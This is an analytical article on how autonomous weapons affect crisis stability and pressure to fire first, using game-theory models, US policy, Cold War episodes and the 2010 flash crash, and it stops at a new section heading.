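# Reciprocal automation and "use it or lose it" pressure in crises between states with autonomous weapons

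## What do crisis stability and "use it or lose it" pressure mean?

When two hostile states have forces within reach of each other, the danger of war depends partly on what each would lose by waiting. Strategists call a crisis stable when neither side gains by attacking first or attacking quickly. Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without a further human decision. They affect crisis stability because they act faster than people can, and because outsiders cannot easily tell how much freedom their owners have given them. Each side may hand firing decisions to machines, or prepare to, because it expects the other to do so. The term "reciprocal automation" describes this pattern but is not the name of an established theory.

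In a hypothetical case, two navies have each sent a swarm of armed drones into the same strait, and the nearest craft are a few hundred metres apart. An officer must approve every attack by either swarm, but neither admiral knows that the other side has this rule. If the rival's drones need approval, an admiral may have a few minutes to call her capital or back away, but if they don't, the first sign of an attack could be the loss of half her swarm. Nobody in either government wants a war over the strait. Still, one admiral asks her staff whether she should let her drones fire without approval until things calm down, and she supposes that the other admiral is asking the same thing.

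### Crisis stability and arms-race stability

The terms for this come from the nuclear standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union. In a 1985 study of missile defence, the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, defined crisis stability as the degree to which the characteristics of strategic forces might, in a crisis, "reduce incentives to initiate the use of nuclear weapons". On this account, weapons are destabilising if they add incentives to attack, and particularly to attack "quickly before there is much time to collect reliable information". Haste matters most in the strait, because neither admiral wants to attack but both have a reason to decide before they have much information.

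The study analyzed the choice of a leader who weighs the risks of striking first against the risk that the enemy will. His incentive to strike grows as he sees less chance of avoiding war and more advantage in going first rather than second. Forces therefore add to stability when it makes little difference who goes first, for instance because an attack cannot reach the weapons kept for retaliation. If both sides build such forces, a leader gains less by striking first and has less reason to fear that the enemy is tempted to. Missile submarines at sea did well by this test, while large numbers of accurate land-based missiles with several warheads each did badly because they could threaten the other side's retaliatory forces.

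Crisis stability comes in degrees and depends in good part on perception. Declared American policy excluded a pre-emptive strike, but the Office of Technology Assessment said the issue was whether Soviet leaders would believe that the policy would hold in a crisis. The admirals face the same problem. A standing order that an officer must approve every attack will not calm a rival who has not heard of it or who expects it to lapse under pressure.

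Arms-race stability is separate from crisis stability and concerns the scope and pace of weapons building. A deployment is destabilising in this sense if it leads the other side to deploy something in reply, and the reply prompts the first side to deploy more. This happens over years, whereas crisis stability concerns forces already in place and decisions due in days or minutes. Altmann and Sauer (2017), who belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and favour a ban on autonomous weapons, argue in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* that these weapons damage both kinds of stability. They also describe how each kind of instability feeds the other. Multiple-warhead missiles came out of an arms race and made crises more dangerous, while fear of a first strike gave governments a motive to put missiles on nuclear submarines. Those submarines added to the arms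 race, but they also gave both sides less reason to shoot early.

Reciprocal automation can happen quickly or slowly. The admiral in the strait is thinking of the quick kind, a change of setting on weapons that she already has. The slow kind is decided in peacetime. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines except in things faster than human reaction, such as cyber or electronic warfare. Altmann and Sauer quote him adding that a competitor might be more willing to delegate, and that the United States would then have to decide how to compete. Ten years later the same thought appeared in doctrine. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a June 2026 Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, revised US targeting guidance said that the speed of war and adversaries' advances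 in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

### What a side can lose by waiting

"Use it or lose it" pressure is the incentive to use a force now because the force, or the ability to command it, may be destroyed if one waits. The obvious risk is losing the weapons themselves, such as a missile in a fixed silo or a drone swarm within range of another swarm.

A side can also lose the use of intact weapons if its command links fail. The Office of Technology Assessment therefore required that the chain of command survive an attack along with the retaliatory weapons. *Assessing the Dangers* (Klare, 2023), a report for the Arms Control Association, describes how a state that detects a cyberattack on its nuclear command systems during a crisis might conclude that a nuclear strike has begun and launch its weapons so as not to lose them. Drones are more exposed, because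 a remotely operated craft depends on a radio link that an enemy can jam. The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomy, since replaced, required designers to ensure that an unmanned platform with semi-autonomous weapons would not pick new targets when communications failed. This was a sensible safety rule, but it also means that an enemy can disarm part of a swarm by jamming it.

A side may also run out of time to reply, even if it still has weapons and working communication links. Cold War leaders had roughly 10 to 30 minutes to respond to ballistic missiles and hours to respond to bombers. Altmann and Sauer point out that people used this time to double-check warnings. These checks exposed false signs of nuclear attack caused by sunlight reflected off clouds and by a training tape accidentally fed into a warning system. Between two swarms at close quarters, the control software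 would have to react within a split second.

Nuclear states had answers to these fears long before drone swarms existed. Launch on warning means firing one's missiles after sensors report an attack but before the enemy warheads arrive. This saves the missiles, but the decision to fire rests on sensor reports alone. Pre-delegation means authorizing a subordinate in advance to fire under stated conditions. Forces in the field can then respond even if an enemy cuts off the capital, but national leaders give up some control over whether the war starts. The *Introduction* to a 2026 roundtable on emerging technologies and strategic stability lists both among the changes that states might make if new technology threatens their nuclear forces, and warns that such changes could reduce stability further.

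The *Introduction* recounts an episode, taken from the political scientist Scott Sagan, that illustrates the danger. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, a bear at the perimeter of a base near Duluth, Minnesota, set off an alert that spread to other bases in the region. At Volk airfield in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm sounded, signalling the start of a war. An officer realised the mistake before nuclear-armed interceptors took off.

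An autonomous weapon amounts to pre-delegation to a machine, because the commander sets the conditions beforehand and the software applies them. This reassures an admiral who fears jamming or delay, since the weapon needs no communications link and does not have to wait for a reply from headquarters. But it also leaves the opposing admiral less time to respond, which strengthens the case for automating on that side too. New technology does not always add to this pressure. The *Introduction* also notes that better surveillance from space can give governments more time to understand a crisis, and that secure networks help leaders convey their intent to forces in the field.

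### Who selects the target

The main American policy on these weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once someone has switched it on, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the 2012 version said "human operator" and that the new one drops "human". This barely changes the meaning, since the glossary still defines an operator as a person.

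With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person selects the target and the machine may do everything else, including tracking, timing the shot and homing in. Writers often call this having a human "in the loop", which is close to approving each shot, but an operator may also approve a specific group, such as one formation of tanks, and leave the rest to the weapons. Under the directive, a whole class of targets does not count as a group. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes one awkward case, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and the swarm would have to hunt for them one by one. It is hard to say whether a person has still selected those targets.

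A supervised weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a human "on the loop" watches and can stop it. The Pentagon classes this as an autonomous weapon, which seems right when analysing a crisis, because the operator's veto becomes less useful as the time to use it shrinks. The most autonomous weapons involve no operator after activation. Ukrainian intelligence has described one such weapon, the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025. It can reportedly find, select and attack a target with radio control cut off.

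The same weapon can move between these degrees. Just Security's example is the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission alone. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final call on whether to attack, which puts the human back in the loop. The degree therefore depends largely on operating procedure, which an admiral looking at the drones across the strait cannot see.

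Official statements would not reassure her either. American policy does not require a human in the loop, as Horowitz pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). When Bloomberg asked about the new targeting doctrine, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both can be true, since practice may be stricter than policy, but a rival planning for the worst will probably base its plans on the policy. The definitions may also change, because a 2026 presidential memorandum required the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

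### Point defences and weapons that hunt

For decades, militaries have let machines fire without human permission in one setting, the last-ditch defence of a ship or base against incoming missiles and mortar shells, where a human would be too slow. Altmann and Sauer call such systems automatic. They are stationary or fixed to a ship or trailer, shoot at objects, not people, and repeat pre-programmed actions within tight limits. Altmann and Sauer worry instead about weapons that move through open and changing surroundings for long periods and attack many kinds of target, some with people inside.

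The difference matters for crisis stability because a point defence mainly threatens whatever comes at it, so a rival who keeps his distance loses nothing by waiting. A weapon that goes out to search for targets can threaten him even if he stays away.

In practice the boundary is blurred. Altmann and Sauer mention defensive systems that automatically fire back at the source of incoming fire, and Just Security mentions the Israeli Harpy, which could find and destroy enemy radars on its own in the early 1990s. American rules have also become more permissive. In 2012 the Department of Defense allowed supervised autonomous weapons for local defence against time-critical or saturation attacks, but only for manned installations and platforms. The 2023 directive exempts such defences from its special senior review, and extends the exemption to weapons that defend deployed drones and unmanned vessels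 against materiel targets. A swarm in a strait could therefore have its own autonomous defence under fairly ordinary approval procedures.

### Two routes to war

Autonomous weapons could start a war through human decisions or through software. In the first case, a commander or a government fires early because it fears what the rival's machines will do if it waits. This can happen without any malfunction, and even if the rival's weapons aren't autonomous, as long as the commander believes they are. In the second case, each side's software responds to the other's movements, perhaps after misreading a glint of sunlight as a rocket flame, and shots are fired that nobody ordered. This requires both sides to have given their machines some authority to fire. Altmann and Sauer accept that their escalation mechanisms would not operate against an adversary without autonomous weapons. The two cases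 may need different remedies, because a measure that reassures a frightened commander may do nothing about software that reacts in a split second.

Neither route depends on nuclear weapons. The 1985 definition mentions only nuclear use, but governments applied the idea to tanks and aircraft too. In the preamble to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, the parties committed themselves to eliminating the capability for surprise attack. However, a state that loses its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack, may have lost its main protection against destruction, while a navy that loses a drone swarm loses only the drones. The lower stakes should make it easier for a state to wait, but they also make it easier to shoot, since the first shot may kill no one.

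Commanders also cannot count on keeping a conventional fight separate from nuclear forces. Klare notes that the major powers run both kinds of forces through the same early-warning and communications links because it is cheaper and more convenient. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace calls this "entanglement". It can lead to inadvertent escalation, in which deliberate acts increase the violence without being intended to. For example, an admiral who meant only to blind nearby enemy drones could cut a link that the other side also needs for its nuclear missiles.

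## Why would expecting a rival to automate make a state fire sooner?

A commander who fires early because she fears her rival's machines is guessing what the rival will do, and his next move depends partly on his guess about her. The classic treatment of this problem is *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), by the American economist Thomas Schelling. He wrote it for the RAND Corporation, a defence research institute, and later made it a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked whether two rational players who both prefer peace could reason their way into war.

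### The burglar and the seagull

The chapter opens with a man who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and finds a burglar who also has one. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may think that the man wants to shoot, or that the man thinks the burglar wants to shoot, and either thought gives him a reason to shoot first. The man can reason the same way. It looks as though a temptation too small to cause an attack by itself could grow with each round of suspicion until somebody shoots.

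In the simplest version of the problem, Schelling found that fear of the other side either makes no difference or makes war certain. He gave each player a fixed chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake, and let both players know both chances. Peace was worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and falling victim to a surprise −0.5. If each player has a 20% chance of attacking irrationally, a joint decision to hold is worth 0.64 to each and attacking only 0.4, so both hold. If the chances are 80%, holding is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. When both chances are below 50%, each player can see that the other has no good reason to attack. When even one is above 50%, both attack, because the player less likely to attack irrationally does so in self-defence and the other expects this.

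The fear does build up by degrees if the players rely on warning systems that make mistakes. A warning system can mistake an attacking aircraft for a seagull, so that nobody responds, or mistake a seagull for an aircraft and provoke an unjustified attack. For a given budget, a government can usually make one of these errors rarer only by making the other more common. A government that becomes more afraid of attack will sensibly require less evidence before responding, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. This increases the danger to the other government, which adjusts its own system in the same way. Schelling called such a system "the rational, mechanical counterpart of our nervousness" in front of the burglar.

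Whether the fear levels off depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose each government's risk of a mistaken attack rises by half a point for every point the other's rises. An initial increase of 6 points on one side then grows to a total of 8 points there and 4 on the other, and stops. If each side's risk rises by more than one point for every point the other's rises, nothing in the model stops the increase.

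An autonomous weapon uses the same software to detect an attack and to fire. Someone has to set how much evidence the software needs before it treats a movement as an attack. If an admiral hears that the rival's swarm may fire without approval and tells her staff to lower that threshold, she is making the adjustment that Schelling described. She can do this in a moment, and her rival may not learn of the change until her weapons first fire by mistake.

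Schelling thought better warning could reduce the overall danger, because a side that is hard to surprise gives its enemy less reason to try, and this can outweigh the extra risk of false alarms. He even thought a side might gain by paying for its enemy's alert system, or by visibly reducing its own ability to attack by surprise. He compared this to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they can't do business.

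### What waiting costs

Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, put the decision in a form that fits the two navies in the strait. Daniel Ellsberg, also an economist at RAND, asked how likely an American attack would have to seem before Soviet leaders did better by attacking than by waiting. He called this probability the "critical risk". The admiral has a critical risk too. Nobody loses anything if both sides hold, so it depends on the other three costs in this table:

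| | Rival holds | Rival fires |
|---|---|---|
| **She holds** | 0 | *b* |
| **She fires** | *a* | *c* |

Here *a* is the cost of starting a fight that her rival was not going to start, *b* is the cost of waiting while he fires, and *c* is the cost if both fire. If she puts the chance that he will fire at *p*, holding costs her *pb* on average and firing costs (1 − *p*)*a* + *pc*. Firing is the cheaper choice when *p* is greater than

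*a* / (*a* + *b* − *c*).

This assumes that *b* is greater than *c*, meaning that she suffers more if he fires while she holds than if both fire at the same time. If *b* is smaller than *c*, she should hold even if she is certain that he will fire.

The figures below are inventions that show how the critical risk moves, and they do not estimate the losses of any real force.

| Situation | *a* | *b* | *c* | Critical risk |
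|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's drones need human approval | 40 | 100 | 70 | 57% |
| Rival's drones are automated | 40 | 160 | 70 | 31% |
| She thinks automation 50% likely | 40 | 130 | 70 | 40% |
| Her own force can survive a first blow | 40 | 80 | 70 | 80% |

Suppose she thinks that an attack is as likely as not. If she fires, she loses 55 on average in every row. If the rival's drones need approval, she loses 50 by holding, so she holds. If they are automated and can destroy far more of her swarm before she replies, she loses 80 by holding and does better to fire, even though the rival's intentions haven't changed. Suspecting that his drones are automated can be enough to make firing the better choice. At even odds that they are, she loses 65 by holding, still more than 55. But if her own force can survive a first strike, she loses only 40 by holding, and she does better to wait until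 she is 80% sure of an attack.

The pressure to fire comes from the gap between *b* and *c*, which is how much less the admiral loses by firing at the same time as her rival instead of waiting, rather than from the amount of damage automation can do. If the rival's automation made a simultaneous exchange worse by as much as it made waiting worse, so that *c* rose to 130 while *b* rose to 160, the critical risk would return to 57%. The gap widens if the rival's first salvo can settle the fight, but it may not if the rival is strong but slow. Automation can also add to the danger by raising *p*, if she thinks his software might fire by mistake.

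If the admiral's own drones return fire instantly, she loses less by letting her rival shoot first, so her *b* falls and she can be more patient, but her rival's *b* rises. Suppose that automation takes 20 off the owner's *b* and adds 60 to the other side's. An automated navy then has a critical risk of 80%, while its unautomated neighbour has one of 31%. If the neighbour automates as well, both have a *b* of 140 and a critical risk of 36%. This reciprocal automation leaves each side needing less evidence to open fire than when both kept people in charge, even though each side's decision to automate made sense by itself. With other numbers, the calming effect of a side's own automation could outweigh the pressure from its rival's.

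Ellsberg saw a similar pattern in a plan to put American missiles in Europe on fixed, unprotected sites. The missiles would add little to American retaliation, because Soviet missiles and bombers could destroy them on the ground, but they would make an American first strike more effective. Soviet leaders would lose more by waiting and American leaders would gain more by going first, so the critical risk would fall for both sides. Submarines and protected missiles had the opposite effect, because they could survive an attack without adding much to a first strike. A swarm that hits hard but is easy to destroy resembles the missiles in Europe. Ellsberg described his scheme as at most "a machine for asking useful questions".

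### Both hold or both fire

With the original losses of 40, 100 and 70, the game has two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither admiral can do better by changing course alone. In one, both hold, and in the other, both fire. If the admiral is sure that her rival will hold, she loses nothing by holding and 40 by firing. If she is sure that he will fire, she loses 70 by firing and 100 by holding. He faces the same choice. Both would much prefer that neither fires, but each will hold only if the other is expected to hold.

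Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, studied how slight uncertainty affects such expectations. They distinguish a predatory motive for attack, what a player gains by attacking a peaceful neighbour, from a pre-emptive motive, what it saves by attacking a neighbour who is attacking anyway. If both players know exactly how much peace is worth, only the predatory motive decides whether peace can last. Neither admiral gains by attacking a peaceful rival, so under that condition peace in the strait could survive however large *b* became. But if the players have slightly different readings of what peace is worth, neither can be certain what the other will do, and the pre-emptive motive also matters. For two equally armed players, peace then lasts only if *a* is greater than *b* − *c*.

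This is the same as requiring a critical risk above 50%. Roughly, this is because a player whose own reading leaves her undecided can't tell whether the other player's reading is slightly higher or lower than hers, so she must treat his two choices as equally likely. The original costs pass the test, with 40 against 30, and so does the force that can survive a first strike, with 40 against 10. If the rival's drones are automated, *b* − *c* is 90 and peace fails. Peace fails even if the admiral thinks automation is only as likely as not, since *b* − *c* is then 60. Chassang and Padro i Miquel showed that the test still applies when the players' readings are almost perfectly accurate, so slightly better intelligence might not help much.

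In the model, more weapons can either deter an attack or encourage one. Nuclear bombs tend to deter because even a successful attacker suffers terribly. Weapons of intermediate power, such as semi-automatic guns in a civil war, may increase the harm of being caught by surprise more than they discourage surprise attacks. Drone swarms seem closer to the guns, although the model was not about drones. Unequal strength can help prevent an attack, because the stronger side has little to fear and the weaker side has little to gain by shooting first, but only if the weaker side keeps enough weapons to deter an attack.

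The payoff table is only a rough guide, because it gives the admirals two moves, while a real government can also withdraw, concede or wait. Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, built games in which striking first carries an advantage but no one ever strikes. He identified four general conditions that together guarantee this, and concluded that strategists had paid too much attention to first-strike advantages and too little to how several factors combine.

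Such a guarantee is harder to get with more powers. In a later chapter, *Stability and the lack of control*, Powell showed that a crisis among *M* powers is completely stable if each must think war more than (*M* − 1)/*M* likely before a first strike makes sense. That threshold is two-thirds for three powers and three-quarters for four. A critical risk of 57% would therefore be too low to meet the condition with three powers, but 80% would be high enough even with four.

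Pre-emptive war also seems to be rare. In *A Stable Nuclear Future*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) cite the political scientist Dan Reiter, who wrote in the subtitle of a 1995 article that pre-emptive wars "almost never happen". They also knew of no accidental war, although accidents had raised tensions between states many times. This record is a serious reason to doubt any theory in which frightened states fire readily. But it may be a better guide to leaders who had hours or days to think than to forces that can destroy each other in seconds, for which there is not yet a comparable record.

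### A budget of seconds

Suppose a ship has 300 seconds between the first sign of an attack and its arrival. If the crew needs 60 seconds to detect and identify the attack and 90 seconds to carry out an order to fire, the commander has 150 seconds to decide. She can use that time to ask for another sensor reading or try to reach the other side. If the attack instead arrives in 120 seconds, the crew would be 30 seconds too late even if she decided instantly.

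Deciding faster can't make up the difference, because detection and execution alone take 150 seconds. Pre-delegation helps only if it shortens those steps as well. Suppose 60 of the 90 seconds for execution are spent sending the order down the chain of command and verifying it. A weapon already authorized to fire then needs 60 seconds to detect the attack and 30 to shoot, so it can reply with 30 seconds to spare. A commander who refuses to pre-delegate could accept the loss and reply later with whatever is left, or she could fire before any attack begins. If she has nothing in reserve, "use it or lose it" pressure pushes her toward firing first.

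The commander has to choose her settings and rules in advance, so she will plan for the fastest attack she thinks her rival could mount, even if she never sees a 120-second attack. Her beliefs about his automation can therefore shorten her time for judgement as much as the automation itself. By planning for the worst, she also gives up minutes she may have had.

In a talk on autonomous weapons, summarised in GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz traced their effects on stability to greater speed and reduced human control over battlefield choices. According to *Risky Business*, from the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, Horowitz said that fighting at machine speed can help a country win sooner but can also make it lose sooner. He saw a potentially large risk to crisis stability from conventional uses of autonomy, but only some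 risk from greater automation of early warning.

Horowitz (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* how this risk could extend to nuclear forces. If conventional war speeds up, a government may fear losing too quickly to make a reasoned decision about its nuclear weapons. It might then adopt launch on warning or pre-delegation long before any such war began. Time pressure also affects the quality of the decision. Horowitz uses psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive judgement and slower deliberation, and expects hurried leaders to rely more on intuition.

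### States that can afford to wait

Horowitz nonetheless doubts that states will automate as readily as these arguments suggest. A nuclear state that trusts its second-strike capability has little reason to accept risky automation, but one that fears losing that capability may be tempted. He and his colleagues made the same argument in 2019. It matches the 80% row of the payoff table, where a state whose force can survive a first strike has no need to hurry. Horowitz thinks that North Korea or even Pakistan might be more tempted than the United States. Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers could come from a sense that its conventional forces are weak.

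The argument is persuasive for nuclear weapons but harder to apply to the strait. A drone swarm a few hundred metres from another swarm is harder to hide than a missile submarine in the ocean. A government with secure nuclear forces can survive the loss of a swarm, which should make it calmer. But it may still badly want to keep control of the strait, and the officer on the spot may care more about her own force than about the submarines. Horowitz points out that war plans already allow for conventional setbacks, so even a fast conventional defeat need not undermine nuclear deterrence. He makes an exception for countries whose nuclear and conventional forces share command systems.

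Horowitz also argues that leaders want to keep control of escalation themselves, and that their armed forces want weapons that work and obey orders. France, China, Britain and the United States have all said that they will not integrate AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons. The wish for control discourages automation, though perhaps less in some countries than in others. An autocrat who distrusts his own officers may see machines as a way to keep control, because they make him less dependent on people who might join a coup. The wish for control could also weaken in a crisis if leaders come to believe that a human commander will have no time to exercise it.

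Automation can also increase the time a commander has for judgement. If an algorithm cuts detection from 60 seconds to 10, a commander with 300 seconds of warning has 200 seconds for judgement instead of 150. With 120 seconds of warning, she has 20 seconds instead of being 30 seconds short. Twenty seconds is too little to call the capital, but it might be enough to stop an obvious mistake. Horowitz thinks such extra time could make leaders less likely to order a hasty strike after a false warning.

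Having more time to question warning software doesn't help an officer who trusts it enough to accept whatever it reports. Horowitz describes an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people monitored a system with or without a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those without the aid did better. Those with it missed events that it failed to point out, and sometimes followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other indicators that were completely reliable.

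Horowitz expects that people will tend to trust a new technology too much at first and too little after some failures, and that experience will then bring their expectations closer to what it can do. The early period is the most dangerous, because a government may give the software tasks that it cannot yet perform reliably. Too little trust can also be dangerous, since a commander may ignore a tool that would have exposed a false alarm. Horowitz admits that there is hardly any evidence yet on AI in nuclear forces, so his account is a prediction about what states will do.

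### A machine meant to remove the hurry

The Soviet Union may have built an automated system to relieve the pressure to fire early. Nicholas Thompson's *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), an article in Wired, describes Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, which was meant to guarantee retaliation even if an American strike killed the Soviet leadership. By Thompson's account, it lay semi-dormant until a high official switched it on in a crisis. It then monitored seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of nuclear explosions. If the readings suggested a nuclear weapon had hit Soviet soil, the system checked whether links to the military leadership still worked. If they did not, it passed launch authority to one man in a hidden bunker.

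Two of Thompson's sources, Valery Yarynich and a man named Zheleznyakov, said Perimeter restrained the Soviet side. A leader who received an alarming report did not have to launch at once, because he knew that retaliation would follow even if he waited and died. In Thompson's words, the Soviets had "built a system to deter themselves". In terms of the payoff table, Perimeter lowered the Soviet *b*. It did not make the Americans any worse off for waiting, because it operated only after nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

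It is hard to say whether Perimeter worked that way in practice. Horowitz notes disagreement about how it functioned and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, following the Wired article, says that it came online in 1985 and had been an open secret since 1993. If so, it could have calmed Soviet leaders in the 1980s, but it could hardly have deterred Americans who had not heard of it. A false sensor reading during a crisis might also have given authority to the officer in the bunker when no attack had taken place.

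The Soviet Perimeter system is a good counterexample to the claim that automation always creates haste. It was slow by design, required several signs that an attack had already happened, and left the final decision to a person. An autonomous swarm that fires on the first hostile movement has none of these features. Its owner may feel as secure as a Soviet leader with Perimeter, but the rival has to worry that the swarm might fire before anyone has been hit.

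### Cheap drones and cheap wars

The lower stakes of losing drones, which have no crews, don't necessarily raise the critical risk, so they may not make the admiral more cautious. If all three losses fall by nine-tenths, to 4, 10 and 7, the critical risk stays at 57%. The admiral would be just as ready to start a mistaken war, although it would do much less harm.

The critical risk changes if some costs fall more than others. It rises when *b* falls and drops when *a* falls. If *a* falls from 40 to 20 because the first shot kills no one, and the other costs stay the same, the critical risk drops from 57% to 40%. Arithmetic alone cannot show which effect is larger, but experiments on how people respond to the loss of a drone can help.

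*The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020), an article in the Journal of Political Economy, gives another reason to be careful about conflicts that would cause only small losses. In its model, one side's aggression makes the other more inclined to fight if the losses from conflict are small and the first mover has a large advantage. Otherwise, aggression tends to make the other side back down. Small drones at close quarters could easily meet both conditions, so each side's fear could increase the other's. Nuclear weapons probably would not, because the losses would be enormous even if striking first carried some advantage.

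Fear of escalation can also keep states from fighting at all. Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, analyses a model in which an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons sharply reduces the chance of conventional war. Governments have good reason to avoid a small fight that could turn into a nuclear exchange. This could protect the strait if both governments see a clear link between a drone clash and nuclear war. If they regard the drones as expendable and the clash as harmless, they may take the risk and learn only later that it could escalate.

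### When automation adds to the pressure

Automation is most dangerous when it threatens something that the other side cannot replace and must use quickly or lose. The drones may not be the most important target. If a swarm can cut off a fleet's communications or find the launchers on which a small nuclear power depends, its first salvo could decide far more than the fight in the strait. The rival's *b* then rises well above *c*, and the rival may have no time for judgement. The pressure to fire is greater still if the rival cannot tell whether the swarm needs human approval, or thinks the swarm's software is prone to false alarms.

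The same technology can reduce the pressure if it helps a force survive without making it much better at surprise attack. Horowitz suggests that uncrewed platforms able to stay at sea or in the air for months could make retaliation more reliable for a country with few nuclear weapons, but he thinks most countries would be reluctant to put nuclear weapons on them if this meant losing some control. Faster warning helps if commanders use the extra time to check the warning. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling wanted strategic forces that did not have to "go off like a match" when the warning lights flashed. An automated defence that can absorb the first blow would meet his requirement.

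Many real systems will both protect a state's own weapons and threaten its rival's. An admiral might buy autonomous interceptors to protect her drones so that she can wait longer before firing. But if a software update could send the interceptors across the strait to hunt her rival's drones, he may count them as part of her first strike.

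## Can two automated forces start a fight that neither government chose?

An admiral who fires first out of fear still decides to fire. But if both swarms in the strait are allowed to fire without approval, their software could start a fight while both admirals still hope to avoid one. Altmann and Sauer imagine this happening in a severe political crisis, when both sides already think war could break out.

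### A glint of sunlight

In their scenario, the two sides have deployed swarms close to each other and let software decide the immediate response, because they could lose their drones if they waited even a few seconds. One swarm then detects what looks like an attack. The cause might be sunlight that resembles a rocket flame, a sudden move by the other swarm or a malfunction. The software has a split second to evade or counter-attack. If it counter-attacks, the other swarm comes under real fire and shoots back. By the time officers can review what happened, each side may have lost drones and have good evidence that the other attacked it.

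Only the first step is a mistake. After that, both swarms are reacting to real fire, so better sensors might prevent the exchange but could not stop it once it has started. Evasion also carries some risk, because when a swarm scatters to avoid a rocket it detected by mistake, the other side's software might take the sudden movement for an attack.

As with Schelling's warning systems, how far an exchange of fire grows depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose, with invented figures, that each shot draws half a shot in reply on average. An exchange that begins with one mistaken shot then dies out after about two shots in total. If each shot draws two, the salvos grow from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and so on, and two swarms of 100 single-shot drones run out of shots in nine salvos.

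Altmann and Sauer limit their argument to contests between two autonomous forces. That makes sense here, because if crewed patrol boats came under mistaken fire, a person would decide how to respond. But the limit may be slightly too narrow, since an automatic defence that returns fire would also keep the exchange going.

### Why neither side can rehearse it

A navy can test its swarm only against a copy of that swarm or its best guess at the rival's software, because the rival keeps the real software secret and can change it at any time. Altmann and Sauer therefore argue that neither side could test or train beforehand for the interaction between their systems. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, made a similar point in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Even if American systems do well in testing, he said, nobody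 knows what the enemy will do or how the two sides' systems might interact.

Altmann and Sauer also think it is technically impossible to foresee every outcome. Even if only 20 on-off settings determined how each swarm behaved, each swarm could be set up in about a million ways, giving about a trillion possible pairings. Differences in the weather and the drones' positions would add more possibilities.

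A navy can test whether its software mistakes sunlight for a rocket. It can also simulate encounters with thousands of plausible opponents to see how easily its swarm gets drawn into an exchange of fire. These tests would find some dangerous settings, but they could not show that the real opponent won't trigger a fight.

Programs that seem sensible on their own can produce absurd results when they interact. Altmann and Sauer mention an out-of-print biology textbook whose price on Amazon rose to $23.7 million within weeks in 2011 because two sellers' pricing programs were reacting to each other. Nobody bought the book, and one of the sellers eventually intervened.

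### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

A much larger runaway interaction hit American stock markets on 6 May 2010. Share prices had been falling for much of the day, partly because of worries about Greece, and by 2:42 p.m. the Dow Jones index was down about 3.9%. It then lost another 5.5% in five minutes and recovered nearly all of that loss in about a minute and a half. These figures come from *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* (Schapiro, 2010), which the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, presented to a Senate subcommittee two weeks later.

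According to a joint report by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a mutual fund company began at 2:32 to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs can buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of these contracts and soon began passing them back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. These trades counted as volume, so the fund's program sold faster even though few other buyers had appeared.

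The selling program responded to volume that its own sales had helped to create, much as a swarm in the strait might respond to fire that its own mistaken shot had provoked. The crash began, though, with a human decision to sell a very large holding in a nervous market. High-frequency trading made the fall worse but was not its only cause.

A five-second pause on one futures exchange, covering only its own market, seems to have broken the spiral. CME Group, which runs the exchange, says its software stopped trading automatically so that more buyers could enter the market. When trading resumed, the futures price rose from about 1,056 to 1,097 in three minutes. Altmann and Sauer credit circuit breakers set up by monitoring authorities, but the circuit breaker for the whole stock market never operated, because the Dow's lowest point, 9.16% below the previous day's close, was not low enough to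 trigger it.

After the crash, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades in 326 securities whose prices had fallen by more than 60%, Schapiro (2010) told senators that December in *Testimony on U.S. Equity Market Structure*. Only six weeks after the crash, exchanges began introducing circuit breakers that would halt trading in an individual share if its price moved 10% in five minutes.

### Trades and weapons

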